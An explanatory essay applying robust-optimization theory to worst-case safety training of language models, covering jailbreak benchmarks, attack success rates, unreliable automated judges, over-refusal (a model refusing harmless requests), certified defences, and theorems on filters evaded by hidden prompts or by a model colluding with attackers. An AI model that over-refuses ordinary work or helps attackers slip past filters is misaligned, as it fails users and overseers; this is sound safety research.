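# What robust optimization theory implies for worst-case safety training

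## Background: worst-case decisions and safety training

Robust optimization is a branch of operations research, the mathematical study of planning and allocation. It is a method for choosing the decision whose worst outcome, over a stated set of possibilities, is best. Engineers, investors and schedulers use it when a plan has to work even though some of the numbers behind it are uncertain. Since about 2017, researchers have used the same mathematics to train neural networks. They find an input on which the network fails badly, correct the network on that input, and repeat. Worst-case safety training applies this method to language models and harmful requests.

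### Ten crates and a small plane

A loader has ten crates and a plane that can lift 1,050 kg. Each crate is labeled 100 kg but may weigh anything from 90 to 110 kg. Each crate left behind is a loss of 1 unit. An overloaded plane has to turn back, which is a loss of 3 units. How many crates should the loader put on the plane?

By the labels, ten crates weigh 1,000 kg, so a loader who trusts them loads all ten and calculates a loss of zero. This is the nominal problem, the same decision with the uncertain data fixed at their expected values. It doesn't account for what happens when the labels are wrong. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) sets out three formulations that do. In what follows, $x$ is the decision, $z$ is the uncertain data (a capital $Z$ when it is random), and $\ell(x,z)$ is the loss.

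The stochastic problem minimises the expected loss under a known distribution $P$:

$$\min_x \; \mathbb{E}_{P}\,[\ell(x,Z)]$$

It assumes that the decision-maker knows $P$. Suppose each crate's weight is uniformly distributed between 90 and 110 kg, independently of the others. Ten crates then exceed the limit on about one flight in 400, for an expected loss below 0.01. Leaving one crate behind brings a certain loss of 1, so the decision-maker loads all ten.

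The robust problem drops the probabilities and keeps only an uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$, the values against which the loader wants protection:

$$\min_x \; \max_{z \in \mathcal{U}} \; \ell(x,z)$$

Ten crates at 110 kg each weigh 1,100 kg, so the worst loss from loading all of them is 3. Nine crates weigh at most 990 kg, so their worst loss is 1, and the loader leaves the tenth behind. The loader doesn't need to estimate how likely the heavy case is. However, a very unlikely combination of weights counts as much as an ordinary one, and Kuhn and colleagues warn that this can make the method too conservative for practical use.

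Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) lies between the two. It assumes that the true distribution belongs to some family $\mathcal{P}$, the ambiguity set, and guards against the worst member:

$$\min_x \; \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \; \mathbb{E}_{P}\,[\ell(x,Z)]$$

Suppose the loader trusts the 100 kg average and the range, but suspects that one faulty scale weighed all ten crates, so they may all be heavy together. The worst distribution with that average and range overloads the full plane on nearly two flights in three. The expected loss is about 2, so the tenth crate again stays behind. If the loader is also confident that the crates' weights vary independently, no remaining distribution overloads the full plane more than 29% of the time. The expected loss falls below 0.9 and the tenth crate goes back on, so the decision about the same ten crates depends on what the loader is willing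 to assume.

The robust version of a problem can be useful for its speed as well as its caution. In *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization*, Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis (2011) spread an investor's money over ten assets using 300 monthly returns. Solving eight versions of the exact stochastic problem took about 5.2 hours, while solving 600 robust versions took under ten minutes. The stochastic portfolios did better on the historical returns, though the best robust ones came within two or three percentage points on the probability of losing money. When the researchers changed every return at random by up to 2%, at least one robust portfolio beat the stochastic one at every level of return. They ran only one such random trial, but describe the result as typical.

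### From Wald to neural networks

The statistician Abraham Wald developed the worst-case rule between 1939 and 1950, before the field existed. The rule is to choose the decision whose worst outcome is least bad. It has the form of a game in which the opponent moves second and already knows the first player's choice. The loader has no actual opponent, since the crates' weights do not depend on the loader's choice. The developer of a language model is close to having one, because attackers look for what breaks the model after it is released.

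Herbert Scarf solved an early distributionally robust problem in 1958, for a newsvendor who knows only the mean and variance of demand. Allen Soyster proposed the set-based version in 1973. Kuhn and colleagues write that "an extended period of neglect" followed, which ended in the late 1990s with work by Aharon Ben-Tal, Arkadi Nemirovski, Laurent El Ghaoui and others. Bertsimas and colleagues attribute the revival partly to better computers and fast new algorithms for convex problems, in which any local optimum is also a global one.

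The step to machine learning that matters most here came from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They studied image classifiers, which a change too small for a person to notice can fool, and they wrote the training of a resistant classifier as

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

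Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $x$ for an image, $y$ for its correct label, $L$ for the loss and $\delta$ for the attacker's change, which must come from an allowed set $\mathcal{S}$. Mądry and colleagues trace formulations of this type back to Wald. The inner maximisation is the problem of attacking the network, and the outer minimisation is the problem of training it. Because the average is outside the maximum, the attacker gets the worst allowed change to each image but doesn't choose the images. The problem therefore combines robust optimisation over changes to each image with stochastic optimisation over the images.

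### Refusals and the attacks on them

A language model that has learned only to follow instructions will follow malicious ones too. Developers therefore have testers try to draw out harmful replies, then use examples and ratings to train the model to refuse such requests. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) reports that OpenAI did this with GPT-4, an early version of which answered unsafe requests helpfully.

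A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give harmful help its developers trained it to refuse. The industry consortium MLCommons runs a jailbreak benchmark. For its latest version, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models whose weights anyone can download on 264 harmful requests, first asked plainly and then rewritten by eleven known attacks. The attacks raised the share of unsafe answers from 11.08% to 18.65%. The increase was larger for requests about violent crime, from 1.56% to 16.67%, because the models had refused nearly all of these when asked plainly, which left more refusals for the attacks to overturn. Attacks that placed the request inside a role-play or a template drew unsafe answers 35.7% of the time, compared with 12% to 15% for those relying on encodings or small perturbations.

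Researchers report a model's safety under attack as an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) lists three ways to compute it. The first averages over repeated attempts, the second counts a request as broken if any of $N$ attempts succeeds, and the third counts it as broken if any of several attack variants succeeds. An attack that works one time in ten on every request, independently each time, scores 10% by the first method and 65% by the second with ten attempts. Only the second and third methods resemble the maximum in the robust problem, and they cover only the attempts that somebody made.

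Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat the attack success rate as an estimate, much as the survival rate in a clinical trial is an estimate of survival among patients in general. What it estimates depends on the threat model, which specifies what counts as success, which distribution the harmful requests come from, and the conditions under which the attacker works. They argue that two rates can be compared when the quantities they estimate are comparable and both measurements are valid. Published comparisons often fail to meet one of these conditions.

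### Who decides that an answer was harmful

A benchmark produces thousands of answers, so another language model, called the automated judge, usually evaluates them. Formally, the judge is a function that takes a request and a response and returns 1 for a successful attack and 0 otherwise. Its output stands in for an expert's verdict. Early judges looked for stock refusal phrases and were often wrong. The judge that Maple and colleagues built first checks for a refusal, then decodes any disguised text. It then gives the answer two scores from 0 to 2, one for how far it treats the harmful act as acceptable and one for how far it helps someone carry it out. For most kinds of harm, a 2 on either scale makes the answer a violation.

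Compared with human labels, this judge passed 16.4% of harmful answers as safe and flagged 37.9% of safe ones as harmful. The second figure cannot hold across the whole benchmark, because a judge that flagged 37.9% of all safe answers could not have produced an overall rate as low as 18.65%. The labelled sample must therefore have been harder to judge than typical replies. Maple and colleagues caution against treating the absolute rates as precise.

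*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports worse results. It compared four published judges with 6,642 human labels and found them, on average, only slightly better than chance. Correcting for the judges' errors considerably lowered the apparent success of some popular attacks. The sample held only answers that another judge had already flagged, so the cases were difficult, and plain refusals are surely easier to recognise. The finding still matters for worst-case work because the strongest attacks are searches. A method that tries thousands of rewrites and keeps whichever one the judge marks as harmful will find the judge's mistakes as well as the model's.

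A model can also trivially bring its attack success rate to zero by refusing everything, but Röttger and colleagues point out that it would then be completely useless as well as perfectly harmless. Over-refusal, which means refusing or blocking a harmless request, is a partial form of this failure. Their test suite, XSTest, has 250 harmless questions that look harmful, 25 for each of ten types. One type uses words with a second, violent meaning, as in killing a Python process. Another sets a violent act inside a video game. A further 200 questions closely resemble these but are truly harmful, and are included to identify models that comply with everything. Annotators marked each reply as full compliance, full refusal or partial refusal.

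In 2023 Meta's Llama 2, running with its original system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation), fully refused 38% of the harmless questions. Current models refuse far fewer. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested six production models on several suites of such questions and found the classic suites close to saturated, so a good XSTest score now does little to distinguish current models.

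Automated judges are now the main way to measure over-refusal too. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses a judge that grades replies from 1, a direct answer, to 5, a refusal that extends even to safe, related requests. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) uses one that checks for refusals of queries that sound harmful but are benign. This criterion is narrower than the definition above, which also covers refusals of requests that do not sound harmful.

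The two measures need to be read together. Three of the eight models that Maple and colleagues tested gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without one. These models may be robust, but they may also have failed to understand the rewritten requests, or the judge may have failed to understand their answers. The models may also have learned to recognize the form of a jailbreak and refuse any request written that way, even a harmless one. The benchmark results do not distinguish between these explanations, and an attack success rate could not do so on its own.

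### The training loop

Ordinary refusal training uses harmful requests more or less as people type them. Worst-case safety training, also called adversarial training, adds the attacker. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, credit the first such algorithm for language models to Mantas Mazeika and colleagues in 2024. It runs as a loop:

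1. Take a harmful request $x$, together with a harmful answer $y$ that the model should not give and a safe reply $\tilde y$ that it should.
2. Search a set $\mathcal{B}$ of rewritten requests for $\hat x^*$, the one that makes $y$ most probable under the current weights.
3. Update the weights so that, given $\hat x^*$, the safe reply becomes more probable and the harmful answer less so. In the same update, keep good answers to ordinary requests probable.
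4. Go back to the first step. The weights have changed, and the old attack may no longer be the strongest.

In symbols, the developer solves

$$\min_\theta \; -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y,\tilde y)}\big[\log p_\theta(\tilde y \mid \hat x^*) + \log\big(1 - p_\theta(y \mid \hat x^*)\big)\big] \; - \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

where $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ gives answer $y$ to input $x$. The first expectation, over harmful requests, is the adversarial loss. The second, over ordinary requests and their proper answers, is the utility loss. Without it, a model that refused everything would be an excellent solution.

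Searching through text takes a lot of computation because words are discrete. Many recent versions of the loop therefore keep the same steps but search a different set, made up of changes within a fixed radius to the vectors of numbers that represent the words inside the model. Gradient methods find damaging changes in this set quickly.

| Robust optimization | The plane | Worst-case safety training |
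|---|---|---|
| Decision | How many crates to load | The model's weights |
| Uncertain data | The crates' true weights | The attack |
| Uncertainty set | 90 to 110 kg per crate | The rewrites or perturbations included in the search |
| Loss | Crates left behind, flights turned back | Harm done by the answer |
| Nominal problem | Trust the labels | Train on requests as people ordinarily write them |
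| Inner maximisation | Make every crate as heavy as allowed | Find the most damaging attack on the current model |

The match is loosest in the rows for harm and the inner maximisation. The formula does not measure harm itself, because the search in step 2 maximises the probability of one answer written in advance, and a model might give the same help in other words. The loader finds the worst case by adding up ten crates at 110 kg, but no such sum exists for text, so the developer has to rely on the worst attack the search found. Mądry and colleagues had already warned that, for images, one can never be certain a given attack has found the most adversarial example.

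Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2018) narrowed their claim about what the method could guarantee. In the 2017 abstract, they described a guarantee that would protect against "any adversary", but in the conference version they wrote "a well-defined class of adversaries". If a developer solved this problem for a language model, or nearly solved it, what could anyone justifiably claim?

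## What a worst-case guarantee says and what it rests on

With nine crates of at most 110 kg each on the plane, the loader has a guarantee of never losing more than 1 unit. A guarantee for a language model has the same structure. It rests on four premises:

1. Every attack that the model meets in use belongs to the uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$.
2. Someone has proved that the largest loss over $\mathcal{U}$ is no more than a number $B$.
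3. The loss measures real harm.
4. $B$ is small enough to matter.

It follows that no attack in use does more harm than $B$. The argument is valid without the fourth premise, but the conclusion may then be worthless. For example, if harm is measured on a scale where the worst possible harm is 1, the bound $B = 1$ holds trivially.

No proof about $\mathcal{U}$ can establish the first premise. If one crate weighs 180 kg and eight others weigh 110 kg each, the load is 1,060 kg. The loader's sum is still correct, but it no longer applies to the plane. Language models have the same problem. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) audited six jailbreak defences in *Breaking the Assumptions* and found that public jailbreaks in fluent, ordinary language violated an assumption behind each defence. The other three premises are easier to examine in advance.

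### Searching for attacks gives the wrong bound

Write $L(\theta,z)$ for the loss of a model with weights $\theta$ under attack $z$. Any attack that somebody has actually found, $\hat z$, does at most as much damage as the worst one in the set, and a certificate has to lie above both:

$$L(\theta,\hat z) \;\le\; \max_{z\in\mathcal{U}} L(\theta,z) \;\le\; B$$

A search for attacks gives the number on the left, which is a lower bound on the maximum loss. If testers find an attack with a loss of 0.7, then $B$ cannot be below 0.7. A guarantee requires the upper bound on the right, and testers cannot establish it by failing to find attacks, however long they search, because the maximum could still be anything.

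The left-hand number also depends heavily on how the search is run. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, attacked Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, behind a filter that rejects improbable strings of text. The attack succeeded on 99.3% of 50 harmful requests with their full search, and on 88.0% with a fifth of the search steps. At that smaller budget, a slight mismatch between the text that the search scored and the text that the model received cut the figure to 9.3%. The model and the filter were the same throughout, so a tester with the mismatched software would have reported that the defence was about 90% effective.

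The search is hard partly because text is discrete. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), a request has roughly $10^{94}$ possible endings of twenty tokens, which is too many to try. A gradient method also can't move gradually from one token to another, because there is no text in between.

Searching a continuous set, such as the vectors inside the model, removes that obstacle, but the search can still miss the worst case. If the loss were a concave function of the attack, every local maximum would also be a global maximum, and a search that kept climbing would reach the worst case. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, point out that the loss is generally not concave for neural networks, so a search can stop at a local maximum with no sign that a higher one exists. It is also unclear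 whether training on such maxima converges. The paper also proves that finding the worst perturbation is NP-hard for networks built from ReLUs, units that leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. No known algorithm solves every instance of an NP-hard problem in time that grows only polynomially with the instance's size.

NP-hardness concerns the hardest cases, so it doesn't rule out fast searches on particular networks. Sinha and colleagues avoided the problem for smooth networks and small perturbations, which gave them a certificate over a family of nearby distributions. Swapping a word is not a small perturbation in their sense, so for text, the loss computed during training still underestimates the worst-case loss that training is supposed to minimise.

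### An average can hide the worst request

Suppose the search were perfect. The usual training objective would still not bound the loss on every request, because it takes the worst attack on each harmful request $x$ and then averages over requests:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{z} L(\theta,x,z)\Big] \;\le\; \max_x \max_z L(\theta,x,z)$$

Suppose there are 1,000 harmful requests, and the loss is 1 when an attack succeeds and 0 when it fails. If every attack in the set fails on 990 requests and an attack always succeeds on the other 10, the average worst-case loss is 10/1,000, or 1%. A developer could truthfully report this as the worst-case loss, even though someone who wants an answer to one of those 10 requests gets it every time.

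The average limits how many requests can have a high loss. Because losses cannot be negative, an average of 0.01 means that at most 10 of the 1,000 requests have a loss of 1, and at most 20 have a loss of 0.5 or more. The average doesn't identify those requests, and they could be the most dangerous on the list. To rule out a single request that always succeeds, the developer would have to prove that the average is below 0.001, and the result would apply only to those 1,000 requests.

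Attackers choose what to ask and can tell each other what worked, so a weakness on 1% of the requests in the training distribution may attract far more than 1% of the attempts. The average harm over that distribution can therefore be lower than the expected harm per request. The two would be equal, and the average would be the right thing to measure, if harmful requests arrived at random from the training distribution.

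### Who moves last

The order of the minimum and the maximum matters too. Imagine a developer who can train thoroughly against role-play attacks or against encoded ones, but not both, and suppose that an attack succeeds exactly when the developer has not trained against it. The losses are:

| | Role-play attack | Encoded attack |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained against role-play | 0 | 1 |
| Model trained against encodings | 1 | 0 |

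If the attacker has to commit first, the developer trains against that attack and the loss is 0. If the developer commits first, the attacker picks the other attack and the loss is 1. In general, moving second never hurts:

$$\max_{z}\min_{\theta} L(\theta,z) \;\le\; \min_{\theta}\max_{z} L(\theta,z)$$

To see why, fix any model $\theta'$ and any attack $z'$. Against $z'$, the best model's loss is at most that of $\theta'$, and the worst attack on $\theta'$ causes at least as much loss as $z'$. So $\min_\theta L(\theta,z') \le L(\theta',z') \le \max_z L(\theta',z)$. The left end doesn't depend on $\theta'$ and the right end doesn't depend on $z'$, so we can maximize the left end over $z'$ and minimize the right end over $\theta'$, which gives $\max_z \min_\theta L(\theta,z) \le \min_\theta \max_z L(\theta,z)$.

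An attacker who can study a deployed model moves last, so a guarantee has to bound the right-hand side. Tests with attacks that predate the defence measure something closer to the left-hand side. When Chen and colleagues attacked Llama-3-8B with its filter, the defended model refused all 50 requests if the attack search had no access to the filter, and none if the search ran through it.

In the example, the developer can lower the guaranteed expected loss from 1 to 0.5 by keeping both models and tossing a coin to choose between them for each request. An attacker who knows about the coin but can't see how it lands succeeds half the time with either attack. It also no longer matters who moves first. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 proves that the two sides of the inequality become equal in any finite game of this kind once both players may randomise.

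The gain disappears if the attacker can try again. If the developer tosses a fresh coin for each attempt, an attacker who tries ten times has a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once. If the developer instead tosses once per user and keeps the result, the attacker fails at most once before switching to the attack that works.

Randomness can also make a defence look stronger in tests than it is. Chen and colleagues tested defences that make random changes to a prompt before the model sees it. Their strongest attack had reduced refusal rates to zero for nearly all the deterministic defences, but with the random changes, refusal rates stayed between 62% and 88% across three models. Twenty added tokens are enough to change what a request means, so they expect true robustness to be low and conclude that the noise mostly interferes with the attack's search. An upper bound is needed to settle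 how robust these defences are.

### Bounds that hold for text

Researchers have proved such bounds for a few defences. The most transparent is erase-and-check, which Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*. It needs a filter that labels text as harmful or safe. The procedure runs the filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to $d$ tokens. If the filter flags any version, the procedure blocks the prompt. Now suppose that an attacker has added at most $d$ tokens to the end of a harmful request $P$. One of the shortened versions is $P$ itself, so the procedure blocks the attack whenever the filter recognises the plain request. For any addition $a$ of at most $d$ tokens,

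$$\mathbb{E}_P[\text{blocked}(P+a)] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_P[\text{flagged}(P)]$$

Twenty-one checks therefore cover all $10^{94}$ endings of twenty tokens, without a search for the worst one. The certified figure is the filter's accuracy on undisguised requests. It was 92% on 520 harmful prompts with Llama 2 as the filter, and 100% on 120 prompts with DistilBERT, a much smaller classifier that Kumar and colleagues trained for the purpose.

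The amount of computation depends on where the attacker may put the extra tokens. For a single block anywhere in the prompt, the number of checks grows with the prompt's length times $d$, and the DistilBERT version handled blocks of up to 30 tokens in 0.3 seconds. For tokens scattered throughout the prompt, the procedure has to try every subset. Two tokens took 0.32 seconds per prompt, four took 4.59, and six took 28.11. Each extra check can also flag a harmless prompt by mistake. The DistilBERT version still labelled at least 98% of safe prompts correctly, but with Llama 2 the accuracy on safe prompts dropped faster when the extra tokens could go anywhere.

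Erase-and-check's guarantee covers only text added to a harmful request, so a reworded request falls outside it. The prompts it covers also include some harmless ones. Chen and colleagues give the example of a harmful request followed by an instruction to refuse it and explain the danger. The procedure blocks this prompt too, because its guarantee requires it to.

Most other certificates use smoothing, which runs the model on many randomly altered copies of a prompt and combines the results. SmoothLLM, a defence in Robey (2024), *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, changes random characters in each copy and takes a majority vote. Its certificate assumes that an attack stops working once $k$ or more of its characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that this rarely holds in practice, because attack success declines gradually as more characters change.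 It instead assumes only that an attack with that many changes fails with at least a stated probability, based on measurements of two families of attack. The resulting certificate is more realistic, but it depends on future attacks being as fragile as those two families.

Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, give a general condition for such votes. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that the model refuses one altered copy of an attack. A vote over $N$ copies ends in refusal with a probability of at least $1-\varepsilon$ if

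$$\alpha \;\ge\; \frac12 + \sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\log\frac1\varepsilon}$$

For 95% reliability, the model must refuse a single copy 89% of the time when there are ten copies, and 62% of the time when there are a hundred. When $\alpha$ is below one half, adding copies makes refusal less likely. With $\alpha = 0.4$ and 101 copies, the vote ends in refusal only about 2% of the time. The mathematics is sound, but $\alpha$ depends on the attack, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that it stays above one half for every attack in a stated set. Premise 2 is therefore still unproved.

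Chen and colleagues do cover a stated set, namely every text that differs from the original request in at most $d$ tokens. What they certify is a harm detector. In one version, the procedure hides each token with a probability of 0.1 and records how often the detector flags the result. Copies of the original and of the altered text are identical only when all $d$ changed tokens are hidden, which happens with a probability of $0.1^d$. If the detector flags a share $p$ of the original's copies, it must therefore flag at least

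$$p - (1 - 0.1^d)$$

of the altered text's copies. Even a detector that flags every copy of the original has a certified rate of only 10% after one change, 1% after two and 0.1% after three. A majority vote would certify nothing. Chen and colleagues instead treat a prompt as harmful when more than 46 in a million copies look harmful. With that threshold, and GPT-4o as the detector, the certificate extends to 2.00 changed tokens on average, or 2.02 if the procedure replaces tokens at random instead of hiding them.

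This took a million samples per prompt. The result also depends on the threshold. When Chen and colleagues raised it to 0.1 for a set of representative cases, the certified number of changes fell to zero. They chose the lower threshold by checking it on ordinary prompts, and they say this check is not an independent estimate of how often the threshold would flag harmless prompts.

Two tokens is nearly the most that a certificate of this type could achieve for these short requests. Chen and colleagues estimated by hand that one can change an average of 2.12 tokens before a request stops being harmful. Counting changed tokens is a convenient way to define a set, but it corresponds poorly to what attackers do, because a paraphrase can change every token and leave the harm intact, while changing three words can make a request harmless.

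*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer and much stronger certificate, but its figures cannot be right. The method makes 100,000 copies of each prompt, hides 30% of the user's tokens in each copy, and takes a majority vote. The paper reports that 73.5% of requests are certifiably safe against any five token changes, with a median of eight. But if each copy keeps 70% of the tokens, a single changed token appears in 70% of the copies, which is already a majority. If the classifier responded to that one token, the result of the vote would change.

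The theorem misstates the condition derived in its proof. Let $\rho$ be the probability that every changed token is hidden. The proof correctly requires the margin between the two labels to exceed $2(1-\rho)$, but the theorem requires it to exceed only $1-2\rho$. When the defence keeps 70% of the tokens and one token is changed, $\rho$ is 0.3. The margin would then have to exceed 1.4 under the proof's condition, which is impossible because no margin can exceed 1, but only 0.4 under the theorem's. Under the correct condition, a version that keeps just 10% of the tokens could certify at most six changes, compared with the reported median of 28, and it scores 34.2% on a test of general knowledge, half the score of the version that keeps 70%. The defence may still work well in practice. In Cheng and colleagues' tests it cut the success rate of one strong attack from 84.2% to 1.2%, but that result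 comes from a search for attacks, so it belongs on the left of the first inequality.

### What the certified number measures

Erase-and-check and the certificates of Chen and colleagues bound a detector's errors. Those errors are a reasonable stand-in for harm if the detector is right about which plain requests are harmful, because a blocked prompt gets no help.

Chen and colleagues describe two alternatives. One is to certify that the model will not begin its reply with "sure", the opening that many automated attacks aim for. Like the training loss, this has the weakness of tracking one fixed wording. The other is to certify that a judge would find the whole answer safe. That is closer to what people care about, but Chen and colleagues expect it to be difficult in practice.

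It would also add the judge's errors to the bound. If a certificate limits the probability of an answer that the judge marks as harmful to $B$, and the judge misses harmful answers with probability at most $m$, then the probability of a harmful answer is at most $B + m$. Comparing a judge with human labels, as Maple and colleagues did, gives only an average error rate, and a search for answers the judge misses can raise $m$. No certificate described here bounds $m$.

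*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) tested seven models from five developers and found that even their ranking changed with the definition of a successful attack. Chen and colleagues' attack figures rely on a list of stock refusal phrases, as the early judges did.

### If the set contains every prompt

If a developer lets $\mathcal{U}$ contain every possible prompt, premise 1 is true by definition. A model that refuses everything would have $B = 0$, so no theorem can show that a small $B$ is impossible for all models. The known impossibility results add assumptions about what the model can still do, and they apply only where those assumptions hold.

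Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a language model as a mixture of a badly behaved source of text and a well-behaved one:

$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha) P_+$$

Here $\alpha$ is the weight of the bad component before any prompt, and is unrelated to the $\alpha$ in the voting formula. Each sentence gets a score from $-1$ for very bad behaviour to $+1$ for very good. The result assumes that $\alpha$ is greater than zero, that the bad component's average score stays at or below some negative number $\gamma$ after any prompt, and that each sentence typical of the bad component raises the log-odds of that component over the good one by at least $\beta$ on average.

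The rest is Bayesian updating. The bad component starts with log-odds of about $\log\alpha$, and every sentence typical of it adds about $\beta$. After $\log(1/\alpha)/\beta$ sentences the two components are level, and soon afterwards the bad one dominates. The exact theorem is that some prompt brings the model's average score below $\gamma+\epsilon$, and that its length in sentences need be no more than

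$$\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\log\frac1\alpha + \log\frac1\epsilon + \log 4\Big)$$

Because of the logarithm, making bad behaviour rarer provides little protection. Wolf and colleagues estimate from Llama models that $\log(1/\alpha)$ lies between 18 and 30 and $\beta$ between 5 and 20. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, these ranges give prompts of two to seven sentences. Even at the lowest $\beta$, training that made the bad component a million times rarer would add fewer than three sentences, and generating 1,000 answers and keeping the best would add between one and two. They also found that $\beta$ was about five times larger in a model trained on human feedback than in one that wasn't, and conjecture that such training makes bad behaviour rarer but easier to trigger.

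The arithmetic follows from the assumptions, and in an experiment Llama 2 turned to the unwanted behaviour after about as many sentences as the theory predicts. But the behaviours tested were attitudes, such as disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, and a model that adopts a nasty tone hasn't necessarily given anyone dangerous help. Wolf and colleagues also could not extract the two components from a real model, so they used a separately trained model in place of the bad one.

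The assumption about $\beta$ is the most doubtful. Any model is trivially a mixture of two components, but the theorem requires two that stay distinguishable however long the prompt grows. Worst-case safety training shows the model hostile text followed by refusals. If the well-behaved component learns to assign such text a higher probability, the two components are harder to tell apart from the prompt, so $\beta$ is smaller and the required prompt is longer. Whether training can reduce $\beta$ enough to matter is an empirical question. The theorem also assumes that nobody intervenes while the model is running, and Wolf and colleagues recommend methods for intervening at that stage.

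Other results of this kind have similar gaps. *Mission Impossible* (2024) proves that jailbreaks are unavoidable with high probability if attackers can shift the model's output distribution by a given amount, unless training has concentrated the model in an extremely safe region, which is the purpose of safety training. *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026) uses the fact that the values of an analytic function, a very smooth kind, on any small open region determine it everywhere. A model of that kind therefore cannot exactly match one required behaviour on harmful inputs and a different one on harmless inputs. But safety requires only that the model come close, and analytic functions can come as close as one likes to two different targets on two separate closed and bounded regions. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) extends Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that guardrails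 have inherent limits. An argument of that form can show that exceptions exist without showing how much harm they do.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) uses cryptography to study filters placed around a model. It assumes that the filter runs much faster than the model, that it must let nearly all innocent prompts through, and that innocent prompts are very varied. It also assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which are messages that anyone can lock quickly but that take a set amount of computation to open. Under these assumptions, for some model there is a way to write harmful prompts that the filter cannot distinguish from innocent ones. The harmful request is locked inside text that looks ordinary, and only the model has enough time to unlock it.

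Even a filter with far more computing time fails if the model colludes with the attacker by sharing a secret key. Ball and colleagues prove a companion result for filters that read the model's answers. For any model, there is another whose harmful outputs no efficient filter can distinguish from the first model's outputs, even if the filter runs for longer than the model.

The results show that a model can be built to defeat every fast filter, not that the models people use do so. Ball and colleagues concede that their construction may behave in a contrived way, but they argue that contrived weaknesses often become real, citing a 2016 attack on Ethereum contracts that stole more than $60 million through a flaw that had once seemed artificial. The result about answers has a further weakness, because the proof constructs the definition of harm along with the model. In ordinary cases of harmful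 help, someone has to be able to read and use the answer, so it contains something a filter can check for.

The theorems apply only to filters faster than the model, so a developer could also avoid them by using a filter as powerful as the model. Ball and colleagues answer that one might then as well use the filter in place of the model. A developer who trusts a model enough to let it check its own prompts might accept that. They conclude that safety cannot come only from filters outside the model and has to involve the model's weights and internal workings. Worst-case safety training changes these, and the theorems set no limit on how small it can make $B$.

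## Uncertainty sets: choosing which attacks to protect against

A certificate covers only its uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$, so whoever chooses the set determines how useful the guarantee is. *A Practical Guide to Robust Optimization* (Gorissen, Yanıkoğlu and den Hertog, 2015) lists as one of the method's basic assumptions that the decision-maker is responsible for the consequences when, and only when, the data fall inside the set. This assumption is easier to accept for someone loading crates than for a developer defending against attackers.

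### What makes a good set

An uncertainty set should contain the realisations that matter, exclude implausible ones, and leave the problem solvable. *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)* (2019) combines the first two requirements by saying that the solution should be neither too conservative nor overly optimistic. These two requirements conflict because adding realisations to a set can raise the worst-case loss but never lower it.

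How hard a robust problem is to solve depends on the shape of the uncertainty set as well as its size. Bertsimas and colleagues note in their survey that the robust version of a tractable problem may be intractable. Linear problems stay tractable for all the common sets, but second-order cone programs, a broader class of convex problems, become NP-hard even when the set just has flat faces.

### Boxes and ellipsoids

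For a single linear constraint, one can calculate exactly what each set costs. Suppose that a total $\sum_i a_i x_i$ must not exceed $b$, and that each coefficient is $a_i = \bar a_i + d_i z_i$. Here $\bar a_i$ is the nominal value, $d_i$ is the largest deviation, and $z_i$ lies between $-1$ and $1$. The decision $x$ is protected if

$$\sum_i \bar a_i x_i + \max_{z\in\mathcal{Z}} \sum_i d_i x_i z_i \;\le\; b$$

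A box lets every $z_i$ take any value in its range, whatever the others do. The worst case then pushes every coefficient to its limit in the harmful direction, and the maximum is the sum of all the deviations:

$$\sum_i \bar a_i x_i + \sum_i d_i |x_i| \;\le\; b$$

An ellipsoid limits the deviations jointly, by requiring $\sum_i z_i^2 \le \Omega^2$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the maximum is $\Omega$ times the root of the sum of squares:

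$$\sum_i \bar a_i x_i + \Omega\sqrt{\sum_i d_i^2 x_i^2} \;\le\; b$$

If four coefficients can each deviate by 1 and all four decision variables equal 1, the box requires a margin of $1+1+1+1 = 4$. The ellipsoid with $\Omega = 1$ requires only $\sqrt{4} = 2$, because at its worst point all four coefficients deviate by one half. A single coefficient can deviate by the full 1 only if the other three stay at their nominal values.

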